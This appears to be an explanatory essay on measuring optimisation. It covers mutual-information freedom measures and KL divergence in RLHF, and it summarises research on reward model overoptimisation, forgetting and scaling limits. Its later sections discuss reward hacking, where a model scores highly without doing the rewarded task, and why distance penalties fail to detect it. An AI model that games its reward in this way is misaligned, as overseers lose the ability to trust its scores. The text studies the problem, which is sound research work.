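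Economists and philosophers have a related literature on freedom of choice. In *Measuring Freedom in Games*, Rommeswinkel (2021) considers a policy maker who has to compare institutions without knowing anyone's utilities. The policy maker adds a measure of how desirable the outcomes seem to a measure of how much control people have over them. The second measure, which represents freedom, is the mutual information between a person's strategies and that person's outcomes, or the average number of bits we learn about the outcome by learning the strategy. People score zero on it if their outcomes don't depend on what they do.

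Rommeswinkel's main example is bus travel in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. Black passengers had a legal right to keep their seats when a driver told them to move for white passengers, but they risked arrest if they refused, and only a handful refused. Counting the options that the law allowed would make the passengers look much freer than they were. Rommeswinkel therefore considers how often people in each role choose each strategy, and separates what depends on the passengers' own choices from what depends on the driver or on the passengers' race.

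We can apply this to unemployed men who always get the outcome they choose. Suppose 49.5% choose to have no income, 1% choose robbery and 49.5% choose a job. Their freedom is 1.07 bits. If robbery became impossible and they split evenly between the other two options, it would be 1 bit. The option to rob adds only 0.07 bits because so few men choose it, whereas the average over random goals treated all three options alike. Neither measure changes if the men come to value what they steal more or less, as long as they keep making the same choices.

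### How much training has changed a model

Developers of language models use KL divergence to measure optimisation, whether or not the changes are improvements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The KL divergence of the adjusted model from the starting model measures how much its answers have changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the "optimization distance" and adds that researchers watch it closely because a very large value can be a sign of a bug.

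Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how this distance relates to real improvement. Because human judgements are expensive, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements. They then optimised against the proxies. One method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, following the formula

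R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average gold score to zero. If we treat the gold score as utility, R is therefore the change in expected utility.

Under the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 1/3. KL divergence is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

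| Number of answers to pick from | KL divergence in nats | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 10 | −0.17 |

When there are 22,000 answers to pick from, the intended reward is back at its starting value, so a measure that meets the zero condition gives zero power. The KL divergence, however, is 9 nats. The zero would badly mislead someone who wants to know how much the selection has changed the model's answers. This purpose requires only that power be zero when nothing changes, a weaker condition that KL divergence meets.

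The selection has also achieved something, because the chosen answers score much higher on the proxy. Its power is positive when measured by the proxy, just as the robbery's was when measured by the goal of robbing someone.

KL divergence is a poor guide to how much of the change was useful, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect, and advised against using it to compare methods. A change unrelated to either reward can increase the divergence without improving either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the proxy score, which amounts to measuring the change in expected utility with the proxy as the utility function.

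Policies with equal divergence can also have very different results. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes a starting model that gives each of two answers about half the time and a third hardly ever. Switching entirely to either common answer produces a KL divergence of about 1 bit. But one of them can be far better than the other, and training can pick the worse one if the reward model was trained on comparisons from an unrepresentative mix of answers.

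Experiments since 2025 support using KL divergence as a rough measure of side effects. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks and found that how much earlier ability the models lost depended on their KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on example answers, because it tended to find solutions closer to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship. The correlation was 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and in some cases a larger divergence did not come with more forgetting.

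There is less support for using the number to predict when training will go wrong. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a model with 2.8 billion parameters severely overoptimised, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse at similar divergences. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a model that performed well despite a large divergence, after its developers had trained the reward model to score unfamiliar answers conservatively.

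Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. Developers often try to prevent it by penalising divergence from the model's starting point during training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether a similar penalty could work in four small simulated worlds. For each of ten training runs, it checks whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a hacking one. In one world, no such weight existed in any run. Real improvement can take a model as far from its starting point as hacking does, so distance alone can't distinguish the two.

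In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a related result, that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are relatively likely, some policies can get as high a reward as we like while being no more useful than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty for departing from the starting model lets the best policies become as useful as we like. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future sources of reward might not.

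The amount of human feedback also limits what further divergence can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call KL divergence "optimization effort" and derive a ceiling on the real gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

Here K is the permitted KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is how much the true rewards vary. The derivation assumes these rewards follow a bell curve. If p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7, so the ceiling stops rising once the divergence reaches 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit by only 2.3 nats.

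Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score at each size. The predicted curve fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. A developer who goes past the limit can keep increasing the KL divergence without raising the maximum possible gain, and may lose some of the gain already made. To decide when to stop, the developer also needs an estimate of the intended reward, and a zero on that estimate should mean that nothing has been gained.
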